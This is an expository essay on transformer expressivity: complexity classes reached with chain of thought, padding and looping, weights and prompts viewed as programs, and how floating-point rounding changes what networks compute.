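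Whether the circuit needs majority gates depends on the network's precision, the number of bits in each number it handles. To count something across n positions, attention must give each position a weight of about 1/n. With four bits after the binary point, the smallest weight above zero is 1/16, so equal weights over 100 positions all round to zero and the count is lost. Transformers with constant precision, where the number of bits does not grow with n, can solve only problems in AC0. With logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, they can solve only problems in TC0.

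Logarithmic growth is slow, since 10 bits can number about a thousand positions and 20 bits about a million. Theorists often choose it as a compromise between exact real numbers, which would give a network unrealistic powers, and constant precision, which makes many differences between kinds of transformer disappear. Actual chips use a fixed number of bits and round less tidily than the proofs assume.

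With constant precision, no weights solve the permutation problem for all n in one pass, because none can keep track of even one repeated swap. With logarithmic precision, a single pass could keep track of the swap, but if any weights solved the full problem for all n in one pass, TC0 would equal NC1.

The second result depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Theorists have not even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. AI systems have recently proved several results of this general kind, including VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about computing with additions and multiplications, whose proof Anthropic published in November 2026. But the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes,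 and he considers P versus NP, the best-known question about them, still far out of reach. Aaronson wrote a day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that a proof of P ≠ NP now seemed not far off, but even that proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

### Chain of thought as a tape

The chain-of-thought reading changes the machine by feeding each generated token back in as input. A network can then solve the permutation problem by generating n tokens. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 possible orders of the row, and it writes down the order after every move. Each pass only has to find the latest order and the next move, then combine them using a table whose size doesn't depend on n. The number of layers stays the same, but the n passes happen one after another, so the serial depth of the whole computation grows with n.

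How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. With only about log n tokens, a transformer of logarithmic precision still stays within TC0, because the number of possible chains is polynomial in n. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a chain of log₂ n tokens can take only n forms, and a larger vocabulary gives a higher power of n. A circuit can check all of these chains in parallel, testing whether each token is the one that the network would have produced after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes. Each candidate chain is already complete, so all the checks can happen at the same time and the depth stays constant. A chain this short therefore does not let the transformer solve the permutation problem unless TC0 = NC1.

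A transformer that generates a number of tokens proportional to n can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute in time proportional to n, but it can't solve any problem that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, the class that theorists usually equate with efficient computation. It is easy to show that they can solve no others, because an ordinary computer can carry out one forward pass in polynomial time, and polynomially many passes still take polynomial time. The proof that they can solve all of these problems has to use the generated text in place of a computer's memory.

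The proof uses a Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine a new state, a symbol to write in the cell, and a move to the left or right. A language model has no tape and cannot erase what it has written. Instead, each token in the chain records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The latest token gives the current state, but the symbol now under the head may have been written long ago. A forward pass recovers it in three stages:

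1. Add up all the moves so far, which gives the head's current cell.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was at that cell.
3. Read the symbol that was written at that step.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves +1, +1 and −1 add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote Y, so Y is the symbol under the head.

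The addition requires a trick, because attention produces averages, not sums. After t steps, attention can supply the head's position z only as z/t. If it found the position by comparing these fractions, the same cell would look different at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, describe a way round this. The network also computes 1/t and rescales the pair (z/t, 1/t) to a standard length. In essence, the result is

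(z, 1) / √(z² + 1)

which no longer contains t. Two steps with the head at the same cell then have the same vector, and attention can match them. Most implementations of the transformer already rescale vectors in each layer, so the trick does not require an exotic network.

Some of these proofs idealise attention. The result for polynomial time assumes averaging hard attention, which gives all the weight to the positions with the highest score and divides it equally if there is a tie. Softmax only approximates this. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof for a larger class, showing that polynomially many tokens are enough for everything in P/poly, the problems that polynomial-size circuit families can solve without any requirement of uniformity. That version allows the network to change with the input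 length n. In the 1995 definitions, a program is one finite object that must handle any input, so the version with one set of weights for all lengths is more relevant.

Even if a chain of thought makes a problem solvable, it may not be worth the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 16 moves, and that a model has an accuracy of 0.30 if it answers in one pass and 1.0 if it first writes 16 tokens. If each token costs c, writing the steps is worth 1 − 16c. The two options are equal when

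c = (1.0 − 0.30) / 16 ≈ 0.044

With a penalty of 0.02 per token, the written solution is worth 0.68, compared with 0.30 for answering at once. With a penalty of 0.05, it is worth only 0.20, so answering at once is optimal even though the machine allows a chain of thought.

There may be a better program than either of these. Weights that combined four moves in each pass would need only four tokens, and answering at once would be optimal only if the token penalty were above 0.175. A network can combine any fixed number of moves in one pass if its look-up table is big enough, but the table grows very quickly with the number of moves.

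### Padding and looping

Two other changes to the machine give a network more work space without making it write anything. Padding adds blank tokens to the end of the input. These tokens are known in advance, so the network can process them in the same pass as the rest of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the problems in TC0. They cannot go beyond TC0 because the padded text still has polynomial length and the circuit that simulates the network still has constant depth.

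The proof that padded transformers can solve all of TC0 uses logic. Earlier work had shown that the problems in TC0 are those one can define with formulas about positions in the text, using phrases such as "for some position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a formula with k variables and a text of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal use about n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With two variables and ten tokens, that is about 100.

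Each blank token stores whether the parts of the formula are true under its assignment. The network evaluates the smallest parts first and works outwards, using one layer for each level of the formula. To evaluate "for most pairs", attention averages the stored values over the relevant assignments, and the layer checks whether the average is above one half. The number of levels depends on the formula, not the text, so a fixed number of layers is enough.

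Padding with blank tokens lets the network do more computation in parallel. Unlike written steps, it does not let the network finish one step, store the result and start the next with another full pass. Even n¹⁰ blank tokens would not be enough to solve the permutation problem for all n unless TC0 = NC1.

Looping instead adds depth, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal found that transformers with polynomial padding and about (log n)^d repetitions recognise exactly TC^d, which is defined like TC0 except that the depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^d. For the permutations, d = 1 is enough because the network can do each round of pairing in one or a few repetitions. The same amount of looping also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another.

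About log n repetitions solve the permutation problem, but about log n generated tokens do not, because each repetition passes on more information. It passes on all the numbers at every position in the text, while a generated token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. In the pairing method, the first round for 1,000 moves produces 500 intermediate permutations, and the next round needs all of them.

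In the table, the number of layers is fixed except where the network loops, and precision is logarithmic except in the first row.

| Machine | Problems it can solve | Permutations of five objects, for every n |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, constant precision | only problems in AC0 | impossible |
| One pass | only problems in TC0 | impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |
| One pass with polynomial padding | exactly TC0 | impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |
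| Polynomial padding and about log n loops | exactly TC^1 | possible |
| Chain of thought with about log n tokens | only problems in TC0 | impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Chain of thought with polynomially many tokens | exactly polynomial time | possible, with n tokens |

The classes TC^d, taken together over all d, make up NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Looping (log n)^d times therefore keeps a network within NC, while a chain of thought can take it further unless NC turns out to equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. But a chain of thought has to be generated one token at a time, so it loses the parallel speed that padding and a small amount of looping preserve.

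### Which architectural choices matter

The results so far depend on assumptions about attention, precision and size, which differed between earlier papers. If small changes in these assumptions led to different classes, it would be hard to say which theorem described a real network. Svete and colleagues worked through the combinations for padded transformers and found that only the choices of precision and depth affect the class.

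They define the volume of a network as the number of bits it has available at each position in each layer:

V = D × b

Here D is the width, the number of numbers the network stores at each position, and b is the number of bits per number. For a text of N tokens, the volume Db must grow at least in proportion to log N, because otherwise the network cannot give every position its own label. When this condition holds, padded transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in AC0 if b is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if b grows with N. These classes are the same for softmax attention and averaging hard attention, so idealising one as the other does not affect the result. Adding more width, or raising precision beyond logarithmic in N, does not change the classes either.

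However, precision and width are not interchangeable, even though twenty one-bit numbers have the same volume as one twenty-bit number and either can label a million positions. A network with growing precision can count even if its width stays constant. If precision stays constant, the network remains within AC0 even when its width grows polynomially, because the additional numbers do not let it count.

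For the hardware reading, this means that two chips with the same memory may support different classes of program if they round differently. Only the numbers the network computes during a pass need the growing precision, so the weights can stay coarse. Engineers already often store weights in fewer bits than they use for the calculation, and the theorems suggest that this need not prevent the network from computing everything in TC0.

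Svete and colleagues show that adding depth by looping leads to the same complexity classes as adding layers with their own weights. A looped network can reach TC^1 with a number of parameters that does not depend on n, while a network with fixed depth and far more parameters stays within TC^0. This matters for the parameter-space reading because the problems that the competing networks can solve depend not only on their parameter budget but also on whether they may use the same parameters more than once.

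When precision is constant, the proofs for looped networks need division and remainders, which the network cannot compute in a single pass. The labels for positions in the text supply the results instead. If engineers set these labels before training, the labels belong to the machine on the forward-pass reading, and some of the program's apparent quality comes from how the machine was built.

All of these exact results require padding. The upper limits also apply to ordinary unpadded transformers, but an unpadded network may be able to compute much less than they allow. Attention compares pairs of positions, so each layer does parallel work proportional to N², while some problems in TC0 may need N³ or N¹⁰ gates. Svete and colleagues conjecture that no unpadded transformer of reasonable size can solve all of AC0 or TC0.

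The theorems help narrow down why a model might get 378 × 64 wrong. Integer multiplication is in TC0, as Huang and colleagues note, so with enough padding and precision some transformer of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length in one pass. Multiplication is therefore not inherently sequential, and the theorems give no general reason why it should need written steps. Consistent with this, a two-layer network trained by Bai and colleagues learned to multiply four-digit numbers without them. If a frontier model cannot multiply five-digit numbers without written steps, the cause could be that training did not find the right weights, that the model has too little room for parallel work, or that it has too few layers for the particular method it uses.

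### Constant factors and practical lengths

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the forward-pass and chain-of-thought readings remain distinct even under asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a constant factor k. Making a one-pass network k times faster does not change its answers. Giving it k times as many layers, k times the width or k times as many bits keeps the number of layers constant and the precision logarithmic, so every program for the larger machine is still in TC0. The chain-of-thought program gets every list of permutations right on the original machine, but for any k and any weights, the one-pass network gets some list wrong at infinitely many lengths n. If it failed at only finitely many lengths, a TC0 circuit family could store the right answers for those lengths in a table and solve the whole problem.

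Suppose the worst-case version of the standard assigns 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, with no penalty for time. The chain-of-thought program then has value 1 at every n, while every one-pass program has value 0 at infinitely many n, for any constant k. This is an inference from the transformer theorems and the 1995 definition, not a published theorem. Strictly, the definition covers only faster or larger copies of one machine.

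When time matters, answering at once can be better than writing out a chain of tokens. If the deadline stays the same while n grows, a chain of n tokens eventually misses it on a machine k times as fast, whatever the value of k. A penalty per token has a similar effect. With the invented accuracies of 0.30 and 1.0, and assuming they hold for lists of any length, a penalty of 0.02 per token makes the chain worthwhile only for lists of fewer than 35 moves. A machine that cut the penalty to a tenth would raise this limit to 350. So a faster machine makes the chain worthwhile for longer lists, but answering at once is still optimal for long enough ones.

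For lists of a realistic length, a larger one-pass network may do better than the theorem suggests. The pairing method halves the list in each round. If a network needed two layers per round, 40 layers would be enough for 20 rounds, which is enough to handle a list of more than a million moves. Another 40 layers would square that number. A network of moderate depth, larger only by a constant factor, could therefore solve every permutation problem anyone is likely to set, and the theorem would then be true but have no practical effect.

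The difference between the readings should matter sooner for problems without such a shortcut. One example is computing the output of a given circuit in which each gate depends on the one before. This is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and if NC ≠ P, looping (log n)^d times cannot solve it for all n, whatever the constant d. A network that follows the circuit gate by gate in its layers needs twice as many layers for twice as many gates, whereas one that uses a chain of thought needs only more tokens.

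### Whether training finds the weights

A theorem that a transformer can solve a problem means that suitable weights exist or, in the 1995 terminology, that the behaviour is feasible on the machine. Gradient descent may never find those weights. The theorems also count any wrong answer as failure, so they don't distinguish a network that is wrong on one list in a billion from one that is wrong on most lists.

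Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on short sequences finds weights with which a single-layer transformer solves a state-tracking task using a chain of thought. In this task, a sequence of moves changes a state, and the network writes out every intermediate state. In the permutation version, the state is the position of one object. As far as they know, theirs was the first such training guarantee for a problem outside TC0, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

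Gradient descent finds weights that are less general than the best ones that exist. Huang and colleagues prove that a network trained on permutations can handle only sequences up to a constant multiple of the training length. The network does much better when exactly one move leads from any given state to any other, as with the turns of a wheel. With permutations, many different moves can take an object from second place to fourth, and the extra moves act as distractors that draw attention away from the step that matters.

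More training can make up for this. Huang and colleagues let the network solve longer sequences, train it on its own written solutions and repeat. Each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum their setting allows. The architecture and the use of a chain of thought stay the same, so the machine does not change between rounds. The first trained network fails on long sequences because of its program, even though its machine could run a better one.

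## Theory of weights and prompts as program text

Anything the fixed machine can run counts as a program under the 1995 definitions, so a list of weights qualifies. But it is not obvious where the text of a program made of weights ends or how to tell one such program from another, whereas both are clear for ordinary programs.

### Weights as instructions

The simplest account of weights as a program comes from Pavlovic's *Language processing in humans and computers*. Learning involves a process F to imitate and a fixed interpreter U. The learner looks for a program a such that

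F(x) ≈ U(x)a

where U(x)a is what U outputs when it runs a on the input x. For a single artificial neuron, a consists of some weights and a threshold. U multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. With two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, U outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, one of them is enough. U works the same way in both cases, so the change from "and" to "or" is a change of program. In a deep network, each inner layer is an instruction. In the 1995 notation, U is M and a is l.

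On this account, every weight belongs to the program, even one that never affects an answer. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*, counts only the weights of connections that a computation uses. In these networks, signals spread only from neurons that are on. A network with a billion neurons and a trillion connections could use very few of them for a given task. The computation stops when a halt neuron switches on, and the program that ran consists of the weights used before that point.

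A program of this kind determines its own length as it runs. When a signal reaches an unused connection, the learning algorithm may give that connection a weight, much as a computer that reached a blank address might read in another instruction. The program stops growing once it halts, so no halting program is the beginning of a longer one. A set of texts in which none is the beginning of another is called a prefix code. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, so a reader can split 01011 only into 0, 10 and 11, even without commas. One can give each n-bit program in a prefix code a probability of 2^−n, and the total never exceeds 1.

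Schmidhuber's networks have the prefix property if the environment is deterministic and can be reset. Otherwise, inputs from the environment must count as part of the program. The 1995 definitions also differ in requiring a program to cover every percept history. One run may use only some of the weights that another run needs, so the whole program consists of every weight that could be used in some history.

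### Many settings, one function

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x + 1) + 5 ReLU(4 − x)

ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the sum of the units' outputs. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

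One can also rescale a unit. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so

3 ReLU(2x + 1) = 0.3 ReLU(20x + 10)

At x = 1, for example, both sides equal 9. Because c can be any positive number, infinitely many settings compute the same function. A unit that never switches on adds more such settings, since its outgoing weight can be anything.

The value V depends only on behaviour, so if one setting of the weights is bounded-optimal, every other setting that produces the same behaviour at the same speed is too. The set of optimal settings is therefore large even if only one function reaches the highest value, and two settings in it could differ in every weight.

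On real hardware the equivalence is only approximate. A chip cannot store 0.3 exactly in binary, so the rescaled unit may give slightly different answers. The two settings also behave differently under gradient descent. After the rescaling, a small change to the outgoing weight has ten times as much effect on the output, and a small change to an incoming weight has a tenth as much. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore compute different functions after further training.

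Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, known as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. Among equivalent settings, it favours those with smaller weights. The squares of the first unit's weights add up to 2² + 1² + 3² = 14 before the rescaling and about 500 after it.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks, the size of the smallest weights that can compute a function reflects the length of the shortest program for it. This length, in bits on a fixed universal machine, is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, K(f).

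The networks are looped transformers, which repeat a single block of layers. Each network gains one blank token after every repetition, so its work space grows as it runs. One neuron signals when to output a symbol and another when to halt. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies between fixed limits. With a step of 0.5 and limits of −1 and 1, the possible weights are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The network's width and the number and size of its attention heads may vary, so this is a version of the parameter-space reading, with the size of the weights as the budget.

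Musat's measure of size, written here in units of the step, is

N = Σ |θ_i|^p / δ^p

where the θ_i are the weights and p is any fixed number from 1 upwards. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalises. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, and if all of them equal δ or −δ, then N is simply how many there are. Let N(f) be the smallest N of any network in the class that computes f. For functions that give an answer on every input, the theorem is

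N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof has two halves. The first turns a network into a program. Delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight, then write down the position and value of each non-zero weight that remains. There are at most N of these, and giving the position of one within its row takes about log₂ N bits. Therefore

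K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + O(N)

The error term O(N) is at most a constant times N. It covers the values of the weights, the number of weights in each row, and a fixed program that simulates the network.

The second half turns a program into a network by storing the program's text in the positions of the non-zero weights. Two weights of size δ in a 4 × 4 grid have 120 possible arrangements, enough to name any permutation of five objects. In a grid with b rows and b columns, k such weights can store at least k log₂(b²/k) bits. A larger grid lets each weight store more, because there are more places where it could have been. For a program of n bits, Musat uses a grid with about n/(log₂ n)² rows, which leads to

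N(f) ≤ (1 + o(1)) K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as K(f) grows.

Looping lets the network read this text. Call the grid W. The network keeps two counters, r for the row and c for the column, each a list of b neurons of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. On each repetition it reads one entry by adding up the entries of

ReLU(Wc + δr − δ1)

where the bold-looking last term is δ times a list of ones. The product Wc picks out the current column. Subtracting δ brings every entry in that column down to zero or below, and adding δr restores only the one in the current row. The counters need a number of weights proportional to b, which is negligible beside k when n is large. The network copies the whole text into its work space and then runs it by simulating a universal machine, which takes a fixed number of weights. Without loops it would not be universal,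 and this last step would fail for some programs.

Limited precision is just as necessary. A weight with unlimited digits could hold an entire program, so the size of the weights would no longer reflect the program's length. With a fixed step between allowed values, a weight's value holds only a few bits and its position must supply the rest, which produces the logarithm. Musat limits only the precision of the weights and assumes that the network computes with exact fractions as it runs, which real chips do not do.

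The formula is a poor guide at practical sizes, so the theorem is unsuitable for converting megabytes of code into a number of weights. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, while the grid in Musat's construction uses about 375,000. Even at a trillion bits, the construction uses about twice as many as the formula gives. A more careful choice of grid would narrow the gap.

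If a network's size is limited but its running time is not, the theorem describes the program space. A network with at most N non-zero weights can compute roughly those functions whose shortest program has at most N log₂ N bits. For a million non-zero weights, this is about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped architectures that are universal and have fixed-precision weights, so the wiring should hardly affect which functions qualify.

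The best network under such a budget could be useless in practice. A short program can search chess exhaustively, so a fairly small looped network could play perfect chess with unlimited time, but it would never make a move within tournament time limits. A contest that capped entries at 16 MB but set no time limit would reward such programs.

### Whether training searches for short programs

Musat also proves that, if the penalty on N is suitably weighted, the network with the lowest total loss asymptotically compresses its training data as well as the best trade-off between a short program and a close fit does. The result applies to the global optimum, which gradient descent may never reach.

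Some researchers make the bolder claim that deep learning, as actually practiced, is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for a simple program that explains the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. It considers every possible program and counts shorter ones more heavily.

The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 113. Given about 30 per cent of the possible sums, a small transformer soon memorises them and does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumps to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues described this effect, called grokking, in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what had changed inside. The network had come to represent each number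 as a point on a circle, and it added numbers by adding angles. It scores each candidate answer c for a + b using terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. For 100 + 50, all these terms equal 1 only when c = 37, the correct remainder. The training data contained no hint of this method, and memorising fitted the training sums equally well.

Olah and colleagues found a similar structure in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the network reuses simpler parts, such as edge detectors, for many other objects. A third piece of evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that the same image network can generalise well from real labels and memorise random ones. This makes sense if training favours simple programs, because real labels have a short explanation and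 random labels have none.

Critics have objected that the claim is close to empty, since every method of fitting curves searches some set of programs. That is true, but fitting a polynomial searches a narrow set, whereas deep networks can express almost any efficient computation and still often find something that generalises. There is less evidence that simplicity guides the search, which still needs to be shown. Few cases have been fully worked out, and most of those come from small networks. In the modular addition case, weight decay drives the change, and it's unclear how far that explanation extends. Defenders reply that the tools are inadequate, and that the methods of neuroscience also failed to explain a chip from an old games console, which certainly runs programs. Inadequate tools could explain why evidence is missing, but that isn't evidence that simplicity guides the search.

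A more serious difficulty is that some functions have short programs that gradient descent cannot find. A network's weights can encode a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no fast method can distinguish from chance. But ordinary training that could learn such functions from examples in a reasonable time would break modern cryptography. A milder case is deciding whether the number of 1s among k hidden positions in a string of n bits is odd. The rule is very short, but gradient descent takes on the order of n^k steps to find it. In either case, an ideal search over programs would need only a modest number of examples.

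Small weights are also not typical of networks in general. Musat considers very wide looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. Either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare, or almost no network ever outputs anything. If training is biased toward simple programs, the bias has to come from the training process or from how ordinary architectures differ from these networks. So the hypothesis plausibly describes what training often finds, but it gives no reason to expect l_opt.

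### The prompt as the program

Users of a finished model cannot change its weights. For them, the trained network and the loop that feeds its output back into it make up the machine, and the prompt is the program.

A single machine of this kind can be enough for everything computable, as Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove. They construct a transformer Γ with fixed weights and a vocabulary of 23 tokens. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ such that, for every input x on which φ is defined,

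readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here "generate" means that Γ produces a chain of thought and then stops. "Tokenize" converts the input and "readout" extracts the answer, but both have too little running time to compute the answer themselves. The prompt cannot list every answer, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs.

The prompt is a list of instructions for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit. A jump may cover any distance, but the vocabulary is finite, so the prompt represents the distance as a row of plus or minus signs. For example, this program makes sure a cell holds 1: "if the cell holds 1, jump two instructions ahead; write 1; halt". The jump takes four tokens, two of them plus signs.

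Γ records each step in its chain of thought and computes the state of the tapes from that record, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine. For a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, Γ needs at most on the order of t log t tokens, so using one fixed set of weights adds little computation compared with using weights made for the task. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic for the main theorem, but they also show that precision proportional to log(n + t) is enough for an input of length n. They designed the weights by hand, so the theorem does not establish whether models trained on text have this property.

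In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used automated trial and error to find a prompt that makes a released model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, carry out all 1,857 rules of a universal Lag system. Such a system repeatedly reads symbols at the front of a string, adds one or two at the end according to a rule, and moves forward along the string. With the right starting string, these rules can run any algorithm.

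The machine in this demonstration consists of the model and an outer loop. The loop gives the model two symbols at a time and stores a string that may grow without limit, while the model only has to give the right response in 1,857 cases. A look-up table could replace the model. The result establishes that the whole system is universal, but it is weak evidence that the model can follow a long program in its own context.

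Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result using untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a pair of translators between the symbols of the Lag system and the network's inputs and outputs. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program rather than giving it its computing power. However, finding suitable translators is also training, applied to a different part of the system.

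Other theorems divide the machine from the program differently. According to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), a transformer with random weights can almost surely approximate any given function from a class of fairly smooth ones, if it receives a suitable "soft prompt" made of freely chosen numbers instead of words. In *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), the program is the embedding, which turns the input into lists of numbers. A single fixed transformer can imitate any transformer of a given shape if only its embedding is changed. The proof may require very long lists, though. With H attention heads per layer and L layers, their length grows in proportion to H^L, which is about a billion for two heads and 30 layers.

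Universality also doesn't limit how long a computation takes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a language model fails at a task, the cause cannot be an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would have worked. That is correct if the only question is computability, but a prompt that takes too many tokens to run does not help an agent that has to answer in time.

For a fixed setting w of the weights, with M_w as the resulting machine, the optimum now ranges over prompts:

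p_opt = argmax of V(p, M_w, E) over all prompts p that M_w accepts

Finding the best prompt can be very hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-hard when prompts are made of ordinary tokens and their length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. An efficient general method would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. Even with a single question and answer, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. These results describe the worst case, and people often find useful prompts quickly.

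Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through changes to a prompt of this length. Counting the prompts makes this plausible. Ten thousand yes-or-no questions have 2^10,000 possible sets of answers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows fewer than 2^8,400 prompts of up to 500 tokens, so most sets of answers have no prompt that produces them. This is consistent with the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, because they let the prompt be as long as the function requires and chose a suitable transformer.

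Lengthening a prompt doesn't always help. In the setting of Yu and colleagues, a prompt much longer than the task will, with high probability, make the model give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. A prompt much shorter than the task usually makes little difference.

### Training as the design of a machine

If the prompt is the program, training builds the machine that runs it. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) introduces MicroPy, a simplified programming language that can still express any computation, and trains a small transformer to execute MicroPy programs step by step. MicroPy has few types of rules, so a small set of training programs can cover them all. The aim is for the network to run programs that did not exist when it was trained.

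A good machine may not be a good program for any one task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tasks are equally common. One setting of the weights scores 0.90 on the first task and 0.20 on the second whatever the prompt, an average of 0.55. Another scores 0.80 on either task with a good prompt and 0.30 with a bad one. The first setting is the better program for the first task alone, but the second is the better machine for both tasks if users find a good prompt more than half the time. When the weights are the machine, the best setting therefore depends on how well people write prompts, a factor that doesn't arise when the weights are the program.

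The computation used to search for a prompt, like that used in training, does not count toward the agent's own computation, but running the prompt does. The prompt's tokens take up context and add to the computation needed to answer. Developers can reduce both by training a model to do by default what users would otherwise have to ask for. Lewandowski and colleagues describe such further training as shifting the work of prompt engineering away from the user. The training also moves instructions from the prompt into the weights, so what was program text for the user becomes part of the machine.

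## Experiments in which the hardware changes the optimum

A chip's rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but in one experiment from 2017 they made a network considerably better at its task. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by the researcher Jakob Foerster, describes a network with three layers and no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies by weights and adds constants. In exact arithmetic there is no point in stacking such layers, because

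W₃(W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Wx + b

where W is the product W₃W₂W₁ and b combines the constants. Foerster's network took in images of 784 pixels, passed them through two hidden layers of 512 units and gave a score to each of the ten digits. It had about 670,000 parameters, but in exact arithmetic a single layer with 7,850 parameters could do everything it could.

### A linear network that was not linear

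The network ran in a 32-bit format that stores each number as a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit fraction. The smallest positive number that the format stores at full precision is 2^−126. The gap between zero and this number is millions of times wider than the gap between it and the next number above it. Chips can fill the wide gap with less precise numbers, but software can switch this feature off, and any result that falls in the gap then becomes zero. In Foerster's setup, matrix multiplications kept these tiny numbers and the other operations rounded them to zero.

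Take a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which the chip rounds to zero, so

(a + b)c = 0 × c = 0

Multiplying first produces numbers of ordinary size, and nothing disappears:

ac + bc = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

An operation that turns very small numbers into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged is not linear, so it can serve as the activation function in a network that has no other. Foerster scaled the numbers inside the network down by a factor of 2^125 to keep them close to the threshold below which they become zero, then scaled the final scores back up.

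On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a deep linear network trained with backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, reached 94 per cent accuracy on the training images and 92 per cent on the test images. When the same network was trained with evolution strategies and its numbers were kept tiny, it passed 99 per cent on the training images and reached 96.7 per cent on the test images. This comparison changes both the training method and the size of the numbers. But with numbers of ordinary size, a better training method could only have found a better linear classifier, and OpenAI attributes the gain to the rounding of the tiny numbers.

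Backpropagation could not find the better weights because the derivatives it multiplies together to calculate gradients did not match the chip's arithmetic. For x + b it uses a derivative of 1, which is correct for exact addition. On the chip, a small change in x near zero may have no effect, or may make the result jump from zero to min. The gradient therefore describes an ideal machine on which the network is linear. Evolution strategies instead make small random changes to the weights, run each altered network on the chip and move the weights towards the changes that scored best, so every score includes the effects of rounding. In the notation of 1995, backpropagation was used to maximise V(l, M, E) with the ideal machine as M instead of the chip.

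In principle the mismatch can be much greater. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that for almost any function and almost any choice of gradients, some network computes the function while automatic differentiation (the software that carries out backpropagation) returns the chosen gradients, which could be zero everywhere. The theorem concerns gradients with respect to the inputs, while training uses gradients with respect to the weights. It also proves only that such networks exist, so ordinary training may never produce one.

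### What rounding adds and takes away

Foerster's network relied on the chip rounding tiny numbers to zero, but with other weights a network without activation functions can be nonlinear even on a chip that keeps the numbers below min. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that ordinary rounding is enough to make such a network nonlinear. On such a chip, four layers without activation functions can represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs, for inputs up to about a quarter of the largest number in the format.

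Rounding can also reduce the range of functions a network can represent. In exact arithmetic, networks that use the cosine as their activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. In floating-point arithmetic, they cannot always give different outputs for zero and the smallest positive number. The cosine is so flat near zero that its values at both inputs round to exactly 1, and a weight large enough to separate the two would make larger inputs overflow.

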